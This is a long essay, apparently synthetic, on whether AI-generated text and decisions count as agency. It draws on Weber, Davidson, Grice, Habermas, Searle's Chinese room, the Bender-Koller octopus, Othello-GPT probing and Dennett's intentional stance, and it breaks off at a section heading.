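# Can machine-generated text and decisions count as agency?

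## What action, intention and shared meaning mean

Agency, in philosophy and social theory, is the capacity to act. A person who signs a letter is acting, while a branch that falls on a car is not. In most accounts the difference is intention, and in accounts of speech the speaker and hearer must also share an understanding of what the words mean. Philosophers developed both ideas with human beings in mind. Computer programs now write letters, answer customers' questions and turn down loan applications, and their output has the form of an act. "We are unable to offer you credit" reads like a message from someone to the applicant, who goes without the money just as if a loan officer had refused it. The question is whether such a sentence or refusal needs an actor who meant it.

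A bank can refuse a loan without any employee opening the file, using a scoring program built by people who had never heard of the applicant. The bank may still have meant to refuse this particular applicant, but whether a general wish to avoid bad loans is enough for that depends on what an action is.

### Action and mere behaviour

Social science usually starts from the definition of action that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. He counted behaviour as action insofar as the person attaches a subjective meaning to it, and as social action where that meaning takes account of what other people do. For Weber, a collision between two cyclists is only a natural event, but their swerving beforehand and shouting afterwards are social action.

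A film of the collision would not show the meaning Weber was looking for, and some social scientists preferred to do without it. Barbara Fultner describes the two camps in her translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), a volume of early lectures and essays by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Objectivists look at society from outside and search for patterns of behaviour, as classical behaviourism did. Subjectivists take the participants' point of view and treat meaning as a basic concept that talk of stimulus and response cannot replace. The debate about machines often divides the same way. Someone who only wants to predict what a program will print can ignore meaning, but then the question of whether the printing is an action does not arise.

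Analytic philosophers took a different approach and drew the distinction more exactly. Elizabeth Anscombe proposed in *Intention* (1957) that what people do is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for their reason. "Because of the pepper" explains a sneeze without giving anyone's reason for sneezing. Anscombe also saw that the question can apply to what a person does under one description but not another. Donald Davidson used this point in his essay "Agency" (1971) to define a person's action as an event that the person did intentionally under at least one description.

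Davidson's best-known example is a man who comes home and flips a light switch. He thereby turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, warns a burglar. Davidson counts this as one event with four descriptions. The man does not intend to warn the burglar, but warning him is still something he does, because it is the same event as flipping the switch, which he does intend. If he instead trips in the dark and hits the switch with his shoulder, the light still comes on and warns the burglar, but he does not intend the event under any description, so it is something that happens to him.

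A manager who sets the program's cut-off score for credit does so on purpose, and on Davidson's view she may thereby have refused credit to people whose names she never knew. It is much less clear whether setting a cut-off in March and turning down an applicant in October can be one event, as flipping the switch and warning the burglar are.

Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about what makes an action intentional. Davidson held that a reason explains an action by causing it. On this account, when a man flips a light switch, his desire for light and his belief that the switch will provide it together cause his hand to move. Anscombe denied that reasons are causes of this sort and put more weight on what the agent knows about his own actions without observing them. If he is asked "Why?" and answers "I wasn't aware I was doing that," then in her view the question does not apply. A follower of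 Davidson would therefore look for the right kind of cause inside a machine, while a follower of Anscombe would ask whether the machine has this knowledge of what it is doing.

### Two senses of "intentional"

The word "intentional" has a second, technical use, and the two are easy to run together. Intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that the glass is empty is about the glass; so is the sentence "The glass is empty". Franz Brentano brought the medieval term back into philosophy in 1874 as a mark of the mental, and it covers beliefs, fears and hopes as well as plans. An intention is a much narrower thing: a state that settles what an agent is going to do and then guides the doing of it. (Michael Bratman's theory of how intentions do this work comes in with the model that plans its rhymes.)

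Every intention has intentionality, meaning that it is about something, as an intention to drink is about drinking. But not every state with intentionality is an intention. A person can believe for years that a glass is empty and never intend to do anything about it. When researchers report that part of a neural network stands for the position of a chess piece or the name of a city, the finding, if it holds up, is evidence that the network has states that are about something. It leaves open whether the network intends anything.

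Philosophers also ask how words and thoughts come to be about things, a property they call intentionality. Ink on a shopping list is about milk only because somebody wrote it and somebody can read it, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought of milk seems to be about milk without anyone having to interpret it, which would make its intentionality original. Text from a computer has at least derived intentionality, because people read it and take it to be about, for example, their loan. John Searle thought programs have only the derived kind. Daniel Dennett replied that humans do not have original intentionality either, in Searle's strong sense.

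### Meaning something by an utterance

Speech needs a further step, because a person can intend to say certain words without meaning anything by them, as an actor does in a sound check. Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, set out the missing piece in "Meaning" (1957) and refined it over the next decade. On his account a speaker means something by an utterance if she makes it intending

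1. that a hearer respond in a certain way, for instance by coming to believe something or by doing something,
2. that the hearer recognise that she intends this, and
3. that the hearer respond at least partly because he recognises it.

An intention with this structure is a communicative intention. Grice illustrated the third clause with a jealous husband. If you show him a photograph of his wife with another man, he will draw the same conclusions whatever he thinks you intend, as he would if he had found it on the pavement. If you show him a drawing of the same scene, it will have its effect only through his recognising that you intend to tell him something.

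In 1964, P. F. Strawson found a gap in Grice's definition. A man plants false evidence in a room while his friend watches from hiding. He knows the friend is there, and he knows that the friend does not realise this. He wants the friend to reason that nobody would go to such trouble to get him to believe something false. The case satisfies all three clauses of the definition, but the man has not told his friend anything, because his scheme depends on something he keeps hidden. Grice's defenders have revised the definition in various ways, mostly by ruling out hidden intentions of this sort, and most of them concluded that communicative intention has to be open.

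The opposite worry is that Grice's definition is too demanding. It requires the speaker to have a thought about what the hearer thinks she intends. Children talk at two, well before they reliably pass the standard tests of reasoning about what other people believe. If two-year-olds don't meet Grice's conditions, a program's failure to meet them would show less than it seems to.

### Habermas on communicative action

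Grice explains meaning by starting from one person's state of mind. Habermas thought this was the wrong place to start. His main work on the subject, the two-volume *Theory of Communicative Action*, published in German in 1981, is a theory of society as much as of language. He wanted to know how people are able to coordinate their actions, and concluded that much of the time they do it by reaching an understanding.

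A chapter of Habermas's *The Theory of Communicative Action* compares four concepts of action that sociologists had used and sorts them by the actor's relation to the world. A professor who gets thirsty during a seminar can illustrate all four. If she fills a glass at the tap, her action is teleological, because she picks a means to an end and deals with an objective world of facts. Teleological action becomes strategic when the actor also takes other people's decisions into account, as when she coughs in the hope that a student will offer to get her water. If she stays thirsty because professors are not supposed to walk out of their own seminars, her action is normatively regulated, and she also deals with a social world of rules that the members of a group accept as legitimate. If she sips slowly before a hard question to look calm, her action is dramaturgical, because she is presenting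 herself to an audience and choosing what to show of a subjective world of feelings and wishes to which she has privileged access. If she asks a student for water and he agrees to fetch it, the two of them have engaged in communicative action.

Habermas later sorted actions more simply, by whether the actor aims at success or at agreement, and most discussions use this contrast. He defines communicative interaction, in a passage that Epoché Magazine (2023) quotes, as interaction in which "the participants coordinate their plans of action consensually". Strategic actors influence one another instead of settling the matter by agreement.

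Habermas used J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts to distinguish communicative from strategic action. A speech act is something that a person does in saying something. "The ice is thin" has a content, that the ice is thin, and also a force, since it may be a report or a warning. Austin called what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning, the illocutionary act. He called what she brings about by saying it, such as fright or gratitude, the perlocutionary effect. Habermas noticed that speakers can always declare their illocutionary aims, whereas declaring a perlocutionary aim can defeat it. Someone can warn you by saying "I am warning you", but saying "I am flattering you so that you will lend me money" would probably not get them the loan. Strawson's counterexample had shown that Grice's clauses did not require this openness, and Habermas made it the mark of communicative action.

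Habermas at one point said that communicative actors pursue only illocutionary aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* calls this too strong, and it surely is, since someone who asks for water wants water. The entry prefers a later formulation, on which speakers may have any further goals so long as they seek an understanding "without reservation" and reach those goals through it. It also reports a common complaint about his account of strategic action. Habermas tended to write as if strategic actors were selfish and acted alone, but several critics have pointed out that people can reason from means to ends together, or for someone else's good. This correction is useful for the machine cases because a program that steers a user toward a vaccination may benefit the user, and the steering could still be strategic.

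### Three claims in a request for water

According to Habermas, a speaker in communicative action makes three "validity claims" at once, to truth, normative rightness and sincerity, and the hearer can accept or reject each of them. In *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, he explains what this requires of the speaker. She must want to convey something true, or at least something whose presuppositions hold, so that the hearer can share her knowledge. She must want to express her intentions truthfully, so that he can trust her. And she must choose words that are right by norms they both recognise, so that he can accept them. Truth refers to the objective world, rightness to the social world, and sincerity to the speaker's subjective world. An earlier version of the theory included a fourth claim, to intelligibility, which Habermas later dropped.

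Habermas gives the example of a professor who says to a student in her seminar, "Please bring me a glass of water." Although she asserts nothing, her request presupposes certain facts, for instance that there is water within reach. The student can dispute the truth of this by saying that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the seminar ends. He can also reject the request's claim to rightness, on the ground that he is a student and not her employee, so she may not send him on errands. Or he can doubt her sincerity and say that she isn't thirsty and only wants to make him look small in front of the others.

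Each refusal calls for a different reply. The professor can answer the first by saying that there is a tap next door. She might answer the second by saying that everyone in this seminar fetches things for everyone else, and that she got the coffee last week. The third is harder to answer by argument because, as Fultner says in her introduction to Habermas, a speaker shows that she is sincere by what she does. To show that she meant her request, the professor would need to drink the water when it comes.

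Suppose instead that she had threatened to fail him. She could word the request the same way, and he might well fetch the water. But the exchange would then be strategic, because he would be giving in to the threat, which he could do without accepting that she had any right to ask.

Habermas defended having exactly three claims by arguing that a hearer can reject any speech act from three points of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumes what he needed to show. One critic, Andreas Dorschel, pointed out that people also reject remarks for being too loud. The triad is probably best treated as a checklist that has proved useful, and the cases below use it that way.

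### Understanding and reasons

The boldest part of the theory ties these claims to meaning. Habermas wrote, "We understand a speech-act when we know what makes it acceptable," which involves knowing the kinds of reasons the speaker could give for it. On this view, a student who could parse the professor's sentence but didn't know what would make such a request reasonable or inappropriate would have missed part of what she said.

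Habermas took the idea from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who had applied it to assertions. There are many sentences whose truth nobody could ever find out, so Dummett proposed that to know what a sentence means is to know what would justify asserting it. Habermas extended this to requests, promises, confessions and everything else that people do with words. He added that a speaker implicitly guarantees that she will give good reasons if somebody asks. Usually nobody asks. When somebody does and the matter is serious, the two move to what Habermas called discourse, in which they set the original business aside and argue about the claim itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the speaker's obligation depends on the type of speech act. She must provide grounds for a statement of fact, a justification for a request or an order, and evidence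 of trustworthiness for an avowal of feeling.

Joseph Heath, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Habermas, has raised what looks like a serious difficulty. Dummett's proposal was attractive because it promised to explain how people understand new sentences by knowing their parts and the rules for combining them. The force of an utterance, such as its being a request or a warning, has no such parts, so the explanation doesn't apply to it. Heath concludes that perhaps only the claim to truth belongs to meaning proper. A student could then fully understand the professor's request for water without any idea of what entitles the professor to make it. If Heath is right, a system with no grasp of social norms would fail at something important but might still understand what people say to it.

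A related complaint is that Habermas confused understanding a sentence with agreeing with it. The two are easy to confuse in German because *Verständigung* (coming to an understanding) overlaps in meaning with *Einverständnis* (agreement). The student can understand the professor perfectly and still stay in his chair. Habermas responded by distinguishing weak communicative action, where the parties agree only about how things are, from strong communicative action, where they also agree on norms that bind what they do next.

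### The lifeworld, and what gets done without it

Nobody has to tell the student that the glass should be clean or that he should bring the water promptly. He and the professor rely on assumptions, norms and skills that neither has ever listed. Habermas called this background the lifeworld, a term he borrowed from the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl. Fultner describes it as standing "at the backs" of the people talking. They can examine part of it when a challenge forces them to, as the professor did when she appealed to the custom of the seminar, but they cannot examine all of it at once, because they need the rest in order to discuss that part. Habermas also used the word in a more ordinary way, for the areas of life where people mostly settle things by talking, such as families and civic associations.

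Habermas contrasted the lifeworld with systems, mainly the market and the bureaucracy, which coordinate people through money and power without needing their agreement. A human loan officer who refuses credit by reading a score off a table and sending a form letter is hardly seeking an understanding with the applicant either, though the applicant could, at least in principle, ask the officer why. On his account, much of modern life already ran without communicative action before computers, so the missing conversation does not by itself show that the machine made the difference.

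Habermas thought that systems, and strategic action generally, could not stand alone, because strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. A liar, for example, succeeds only because the victim takes him to be making an honest claim to truth. The idea is intuitively appealing, but most commentators, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agree that Habermas did not prove the general thesis. He had defined his terms so that illocutionary aims and agreement went together from the start. Uwe Steinhoff thinks that communicative uses of language depend on strategic ones, and that the older view of action as the choice of means to ends was right. Heath has offered a separate argument for Habermas's side, and the question remains open.

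Habermas also holds that having intentions presupposes interaction in language, a less well-known claim that is perhaps more important for machines. One can describe an agent in isolation as wanting something, believing something and acting, but this doesn't explain how she came to want it. Her wants are already interpreted in words like "thirst" or "respect" that she learned from other people. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Habermas also argued that nobody can follow a rule entirely alone, because someone else must in principle be able to check whether she got it right. Using a word with a constant meaning is following a rule, so it depends on the same possibility. Grice, by contrast, explains shared meaning by individual intentions. A reader who sides with Grice will look inside a machine first, while one who sides with Habermas will look at how it interacts with others and may doubt that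 anything found inside could settle whether it has intentions.

### What a language model does

Habermas died in March 2026. Paolo Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, notes that he never engaged systematically with generative AI, so the application of his theory to it is other people's work. (Monti's own verdict on chatbots comes up with the Air Canada case.)

The systems in question are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Developers first train the network on an enormous body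 of writing, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, using examples of good answers and rewards for outputs that human raters or automatic checks score well. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools and a memory. A program scans the model's output for commands in an agreed format, carries them out (for example, by searching a database, running code or sending an email) and adds the results to the model's input, so that the model can work through a task of many steps. Engineers call such a system an "agent", but the label doesn't settle whether it has agency in the philosophical sense. Neither does the fact that this description leaves out intention, since a description of neurons and their firing rates would leave it out too.

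### Intention, shared meaning, answerability

These theories place three requirements on an actor: intention, shared meaning and answerability. Each of the cases that follow challenges at least one of them. Intention requires that something settles what the system is going to do and guides it as it acts; a speech act must also satisfy Grice's clauses. Philosophers disagree about whether it is enough that attributing intentions to the system predicts its behaviour well, or whether the system must have the right sort of internal state. Shared meaning requires that the words mean the same to both parties and, if Habermas is right, that the parties have enough common background to notice and correct a misunderstanding. Answerability requires that others can ask the actor for reasons, that the actor can give them, and that others can hold it to what it said or did.

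Human adults usually meet all three demands, which may be why so few theorists had to say which mattered most. But it is possible to meet some of them and not others. A two-year-old who asks for water intends to get it and shares the meaning of the word, but no one would hold her to a promise. Courts regularly hold companies to their promises, though lawyers and philosophers have never agreed on whether a company intends anything.

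## The Chinese room and the octopus: using words without understanding them

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a story described a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, one of Schank's programs could answer that he did not eat it, even if the story left this out, because the program contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts took this to mean that the program understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that it understood nothing, and that no program could produce understanding by itself, however good its answers.

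### Inside the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch arrives with more rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call these batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the rules "the program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". After a while the rules are so good, and he is so quick at following them, that nobody reading the answers could tell them from a native speaker's.

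The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he understands and answers as any English speaker would. To them, his answers look equally good in both languages. But when the story is in Chinese, he doesn't know that anyone ordered a hamburger. Searle concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand the story either, since it has nothing that he lacks when he follows the rules.

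The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three lines. Searle uses "Strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally understands.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
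3. Therefore strong AI is false.

This conclusion is narrower than people often assume, because Searle denies only that running a program could ever be enough for thinking. He thinks brains are machines that think, and he leaves open whether Martians with a different chemistry might think too. A program handles symbols by their form, or syntax, and in his view nothing about their form gives them a meaning, or semantics. He therefore thinks that any intentionality a computer has is derived from the people who program it and read its output.

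### Who is supposed to understand?

Proponents of the systems reply argue that Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the man alone. They say the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises all the rules and symbols and does the calculations in his head, so he can leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese words mean.

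Many critics thought this missed the point. The philosopher Jack Copeland observed that parts of a person's brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the person may be unable to. In his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy held that Hyde knows no Chinese but Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, suggests asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle, and he would not be their author. If anyone means them, it is someone else, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese does little to show that no one understands it.

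Searle had anticipated the idea of a second understander in the same head. He said the only reason to believe in one is that the output looks right, and the two sides disagree about whether the right output is enough to show understanding. He added that his stomach also turns inputs into outputs, which somebody could treat as information, but it doesn't understand anything.

The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't seem to show that nothing in his head understands it, but Searle's critics don't seem to have shown that anything does. So McCarthy's "other conditions" matter a great deal, and good answers alone can't show whether a system meets them.

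A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so at one operation a second the man in the room would take more than six thousand years to produce one token. This doesn't refute Searle, but intuitions about a man sorting cards are probably a poor guide to a process on that scale. A language model also doesn't contain a script about restaurants, as Schank's program did. Some philosophers, including Paul and Patricia Churchland and Andy Clark, agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought he was wrong about neural networks. Searle had considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined the man running it by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes. He found it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. The Stanford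 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his argument here rests on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things, and no longer on what the man knows.

### Letting the computer out

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They would put it in a robot with a camera and arms, so it could learn about hamburgers by seeing them and picking them up.

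Searle again imagined himself in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he sends out control its motors, but he doesn't know this. He follows more rules than before and still understands none of the symbols. He also pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up strong AI, because the reply adds causal connections with the world to the program.

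The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that something can't have beliefs just by running a program. But he said Searle's reply about the robot had shown only that a man sitting in its head is the wrong kind of connection between its symbols and the world, not that every connection would fail. Tim Crane thought that if the man memorised the rules and then went out among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant.

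The robot also raises the question of agency. Cole imagines it smashing much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside with his notebooks, oblivious. Cole says Searle isn't guilty, because Searle isn't the agent who committed the acts. Searle himself thinks there is no such agent, since the robot is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program." Davidson would probably have disagreed with both. Searle hands over each symbol on purpose, and if that makes the robot's fist smash a building, then Searle has smashed it, just as the man at the light switch warned the burglar. He didn't do it intentionally, and hardly anyone would blame him.

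### The octopus on the cable

Searle's man follows a rulebook that somebody else wrote, whereas a language model has to find regularities for itself in a mass of text. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller designed a thought experiment for that situation in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). Two English speakers, each alone on a separate island, talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in one islander's place.

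The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it may get by with a reply like "Cool idea!", because similar messages used to get such replies. But then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and it can't work out what to say from the earlier messages.

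Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks, sounds or the pulses on a cable. They define meaning, much as Grice does, as the relation between an expression and the communicative intention it can convey. The islanders' intentions concerned things outside language, like coconuts, but the octopus received only the form. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning. The islander found "Cool idea!" meaningful because she assumed that her friend had sent it.

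The octopus has a brain and as much intelligence as anyone likes, so it has what Searle thought programs lack, but it has no access to what the speakers are talking about. Its replies can also reveal its ignorance, whereas the man in the Chinese room never gives a wrong answer. That made part of the argument testable, and that part has not held up well. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea about a bear on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. A current chatbot will give sensible advice, presumably because it has trained on an enormous amount of writing about bears. One can still say that the chatbot doesn't know what a bear is, but can no longer cite useless replies as the evidence.

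Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that a clever enough octopus might work out what lies behind the messages. Scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see from the patterns those things cause, and a system that learns from text might do the same with the people and objects that gave rise to the text. They admit that direct evidence for this is limited, but they cite an experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks received only the visible output, yet the geometry of their internal activity matched how probable each hidden state was. This process was much simpler than a world of real objects such as coconuts, but the experiment shows that training on output can teach a network something about the unseen source. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that many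 current models take images as well as text, so the octopus argument doesn't cover them as it stands, though Searle would presumably reply that pixels are only more symbols.

### Words that refer without the speaker's help

Another reply is that the octopus's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts even though the octopus has never encountered one. This reply draws on externalism about reference, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Kripke pointed out that someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still use the name to refer to Feynman, because a chain of earlier uses links the name to him.

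Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this to language models, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). A model learns its words from text written by people whose words already refer to things. If the model counts as a member of their linguistic community, its words can inherit that reference, even if it has few or mistaken beliefs about those things.

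Kripke, however, required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. If language models have no such intentions, their words may not join the original chain. Steffen Koch replies that developers build the models to reproduce existing usage, and that this design substitutes for the intention. Jessica Pepp would drop the requirement because she thinks mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference.

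New names are harder to explain. A model that has just made a picture out of keyboard characters sometimes invents a name for part of it, and that name has no earlier use to inherit its meaning from. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald otherwise treat a model's output as borrowing its meaning from human text, but they suggest that in such cases the model may intend to refer to something, if attributing that intention to it best explains what it does.

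Externalism is fairly persuasive about words, but it explains little about whoever or whatever produces them. The symbols that Searle's man hands out also refer to hamburgers, because Chinese speakers use them that way, and Searle never denied that outsiders could read them. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who pronounces French sentences phonetically without knowing the language. Whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them is a separate question from whether the person has a mind. Similarly, a program's letter about a loan can refer to the applicant and the money without anything in the program intending to refuse the loan.

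### Othello-GPT

To find out whether a model's states represent anything in their own right, researchers have had to look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on existing theories of mental representation, which disagree about what makes an internal state stand for something, and argue that language models meet the main condition in each. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information about the thing, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, relate to other states in ways that mirror the relations among the things they represent, or have been given its role by some process of selection.

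Their main example is a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any description of a board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability, though there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

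Li and colleagues then trained small separate classifiers, called probes, on the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a list of moves. From these numbers, the probes predicted whether a given square was black, white or blank. They were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations carried information about the board.

But a probe also learns from training, so it might have found only a record of the moves in the activations and computed the board from that. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations by hand so that, for example, a square that had read as black now read as white. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. This is good evidence that the network itself was using what the probe had found. In another test, they trained a network on games that began with only three of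 Othello's four possible opening moves. It did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) strengthened the result by showing that much simpler probes could read the board if the squares were labeled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. In 2024 a group of researchers qualified it when they looked at how the network gets from one step to the next and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". The network seemed to use thousands of narrow rules, each fitting some local arrangement of moves and discs, rather than a few general principles. Some of the rules conflict, and the network arrives at a reliable prediction by adding them up.

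Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside board games when they trained a network on directions for taxi rides in New York. The network nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and it performed badly when routes required detours.

The result of the editing experiment still stands, because a network can keep track of the squares by messy methods and still use the result to choose its output. But the findings do count against calling the network's processing "reasoning", one of the five conditions, and Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that this makes it look less psychological. People's mental maps of their own cities are inconsistent too, but a driver who meets a closed road can usually find another way round.

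### From a board to the world

Othello is also a limited test because the list of moves fixes the position completely, so the network could recover the whole "world" from its text. An islander's messages don't fix what a coconut is. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) went some way beyond the game by reading the locations of cities and landmarks, and the dates of events, from the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) had earlier given GPT-3 a few examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, and it could then match names for blues with their codes. To do so, it must have picked up how colours relate to one another, which is the sort of mirroring the structural condition requires. But according to Millière and Buckner, it is still controversial whether language models use such correspondences with the real world, as Othello-GPT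 does with its board.

The selection condition is meant to explain how a representation can be wrong. A frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake only if the state that triggered the snap is supposed to detect flies. If the state is supposed to detect either flies or bees, the frog made no mistake. In animals, evolution can determine what a state is for. Goldstein and Levinstein think training can do the same for a network, because it keeps the settings that reduce prediction error. But a state selected this way might be for tracking only the word "bear" rather than bears.

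A possible answer from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière is that the later stages of training reward factual accuracy and so select states for representing the world accurately. If so, the robot reply was wrong about what a computer needs in order to represent the world. A camera and arms would be neither necessary nor sufficient, and a text-only model could do it if its training had selected for that.

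Searle could object that the board inside Othello-GPT exists only for the researchers who read it with their probes. The editing experiment makes this objection hard to maintain, because it shows that the network's own output depends on that board. So it seems reasonable to grant that some networks have states that are about something, at least in the modest sense that most of these theories require. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that even a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of their conditions to a degree.

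Having an intention takes much more than having states that are about something. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a system could meet all five conditions and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs and desires, and they find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have stable dispositions to act. Evidence of an intention would have to come from how a system pursues a goal, or from signs of planning inside it, like those researchers have found in a model that writes rhymes.

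Othello-GPT was trained on games of random legal moves, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it plays out future moves in search of a win. It tracks the color of each disc, but it is about as likely to propose a losing move as a winning one.

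## A chess program and a grid-world agent: goals attributed from behaviour

Unlike Othello-GPT, which makes legal moves without trying to win, a chess program seems to be trying to win, and people who play against one soon say that it wants their queen. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Dennett took this way of talking seriously and used a chess computer to explain what it is to have beliefs and goals.

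### Three ways to predict a move

Suppose a player carelessly leaves her queen where the program's bishop can capture it without being recaptured. A spectator can predict the program's next move in three ways.

From what Dennett calls the physical stance, the spectator would calculate what will appear on the screen from the voltages in the computer's circuits. This would give him the right answer, but it would take longer than his lifetime. From the design stance, he would assume that the program works as designed. If its code counts a queen as nine pawns and searches four moves ahead, he could work through the search on paper and find that taking the queen scores highest. That might take him years, and a hardware fault would make his answer wrong. From the intentional stance, he would treat the program as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Such a player would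 take the queen, so he would predict that move. He could do this in about a second without knowing anything about the code.

A spectator can also use the intentional stance to predict mistakes. The queen may be bait, so that taking it loses the game ten moves later. If he knows that the program looks only four moves ahead, he can credit the program with the false belief that the queen is free, and he will still expect the bishop to take it.

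In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the intentional stance works on some systems. By "True Believers" (1981) he held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts. We conclude that a friend wants a drink without inspecting her brain. Dennett also liked a programmer's remark about a rival's chess program, that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, though no line of its code referred to bringing the queen out early. A representationalist, who thinks that beliefs and goals require internal states with the right content and causal role, would want to find something in the program that corresponds to the belief. Dennett, an interpretationist, didn't think the program needed to contain any such thing.

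### Thermostats, lookup tables and real patterns

One worry is that the intentional stance works on too many things. One could "predict" that a lectern will stay put by saying that it wants to. Dennett replied that this adds nothing, since everyone already knew the lectern wouldn't move. The thermostat is a harder case, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder" does predict that the heating will come on. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a limiting case of a system with beliefs. It has so few states that its "belief" could just as well be about the level of water in a tank, if somebody wired it to a float. Fewer interpretations fit a system with more sensors and more ways of acting, and Dennett thought there was no sharp point at which real belief begins.

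Ned Block objected in 1981 that the right behaviour could come from the wrong kind of mechanism. He imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a giant table of possible exchanges and giving the stored reply. A chess version would need an entry for each of roughly 10^44 legal positions. The stance would predict its moves very well, but all the thinking would have happened when somebody compiled the table.

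Dennett's fullest defence is "Real Patterns" (1991). One of its examples is a picture made of dots that shows ten black bars with a few specks out of place. You can describe it by listing every dot, or more briefly as ten bars plus a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if it gets a few dots wrong. His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. In principle, one could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could calculate every cell, or treat the arrangement as a chess player and predict it with far less work. Someone who saw only the cells would miss a real pattern.

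This is a good answer to the objection that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. It is less helpful against Block, because the moves have the same pattern whether they come from a search or a table, so Dennett seems committed to saying that the table wants to win. That may be less absurd than it sounds, since chess programs already use tables for positions with seven or fewer pieces, and it would be odd to say that a program stops wanting to win when a capture reduces the number of pieces from eight to seven.

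Dennett also pointed out that Block's conversation table would be far too big to build, so any real machine that talks well must be doing something cleverer. This makes good behaviour evidence of the right sort of mechanism, which is a weaker claim than saying that behaviour is all that matters. Language models are not literally lookup tables. Millière and Buckner note that they memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that was not in their training data.

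### An agent in a maze

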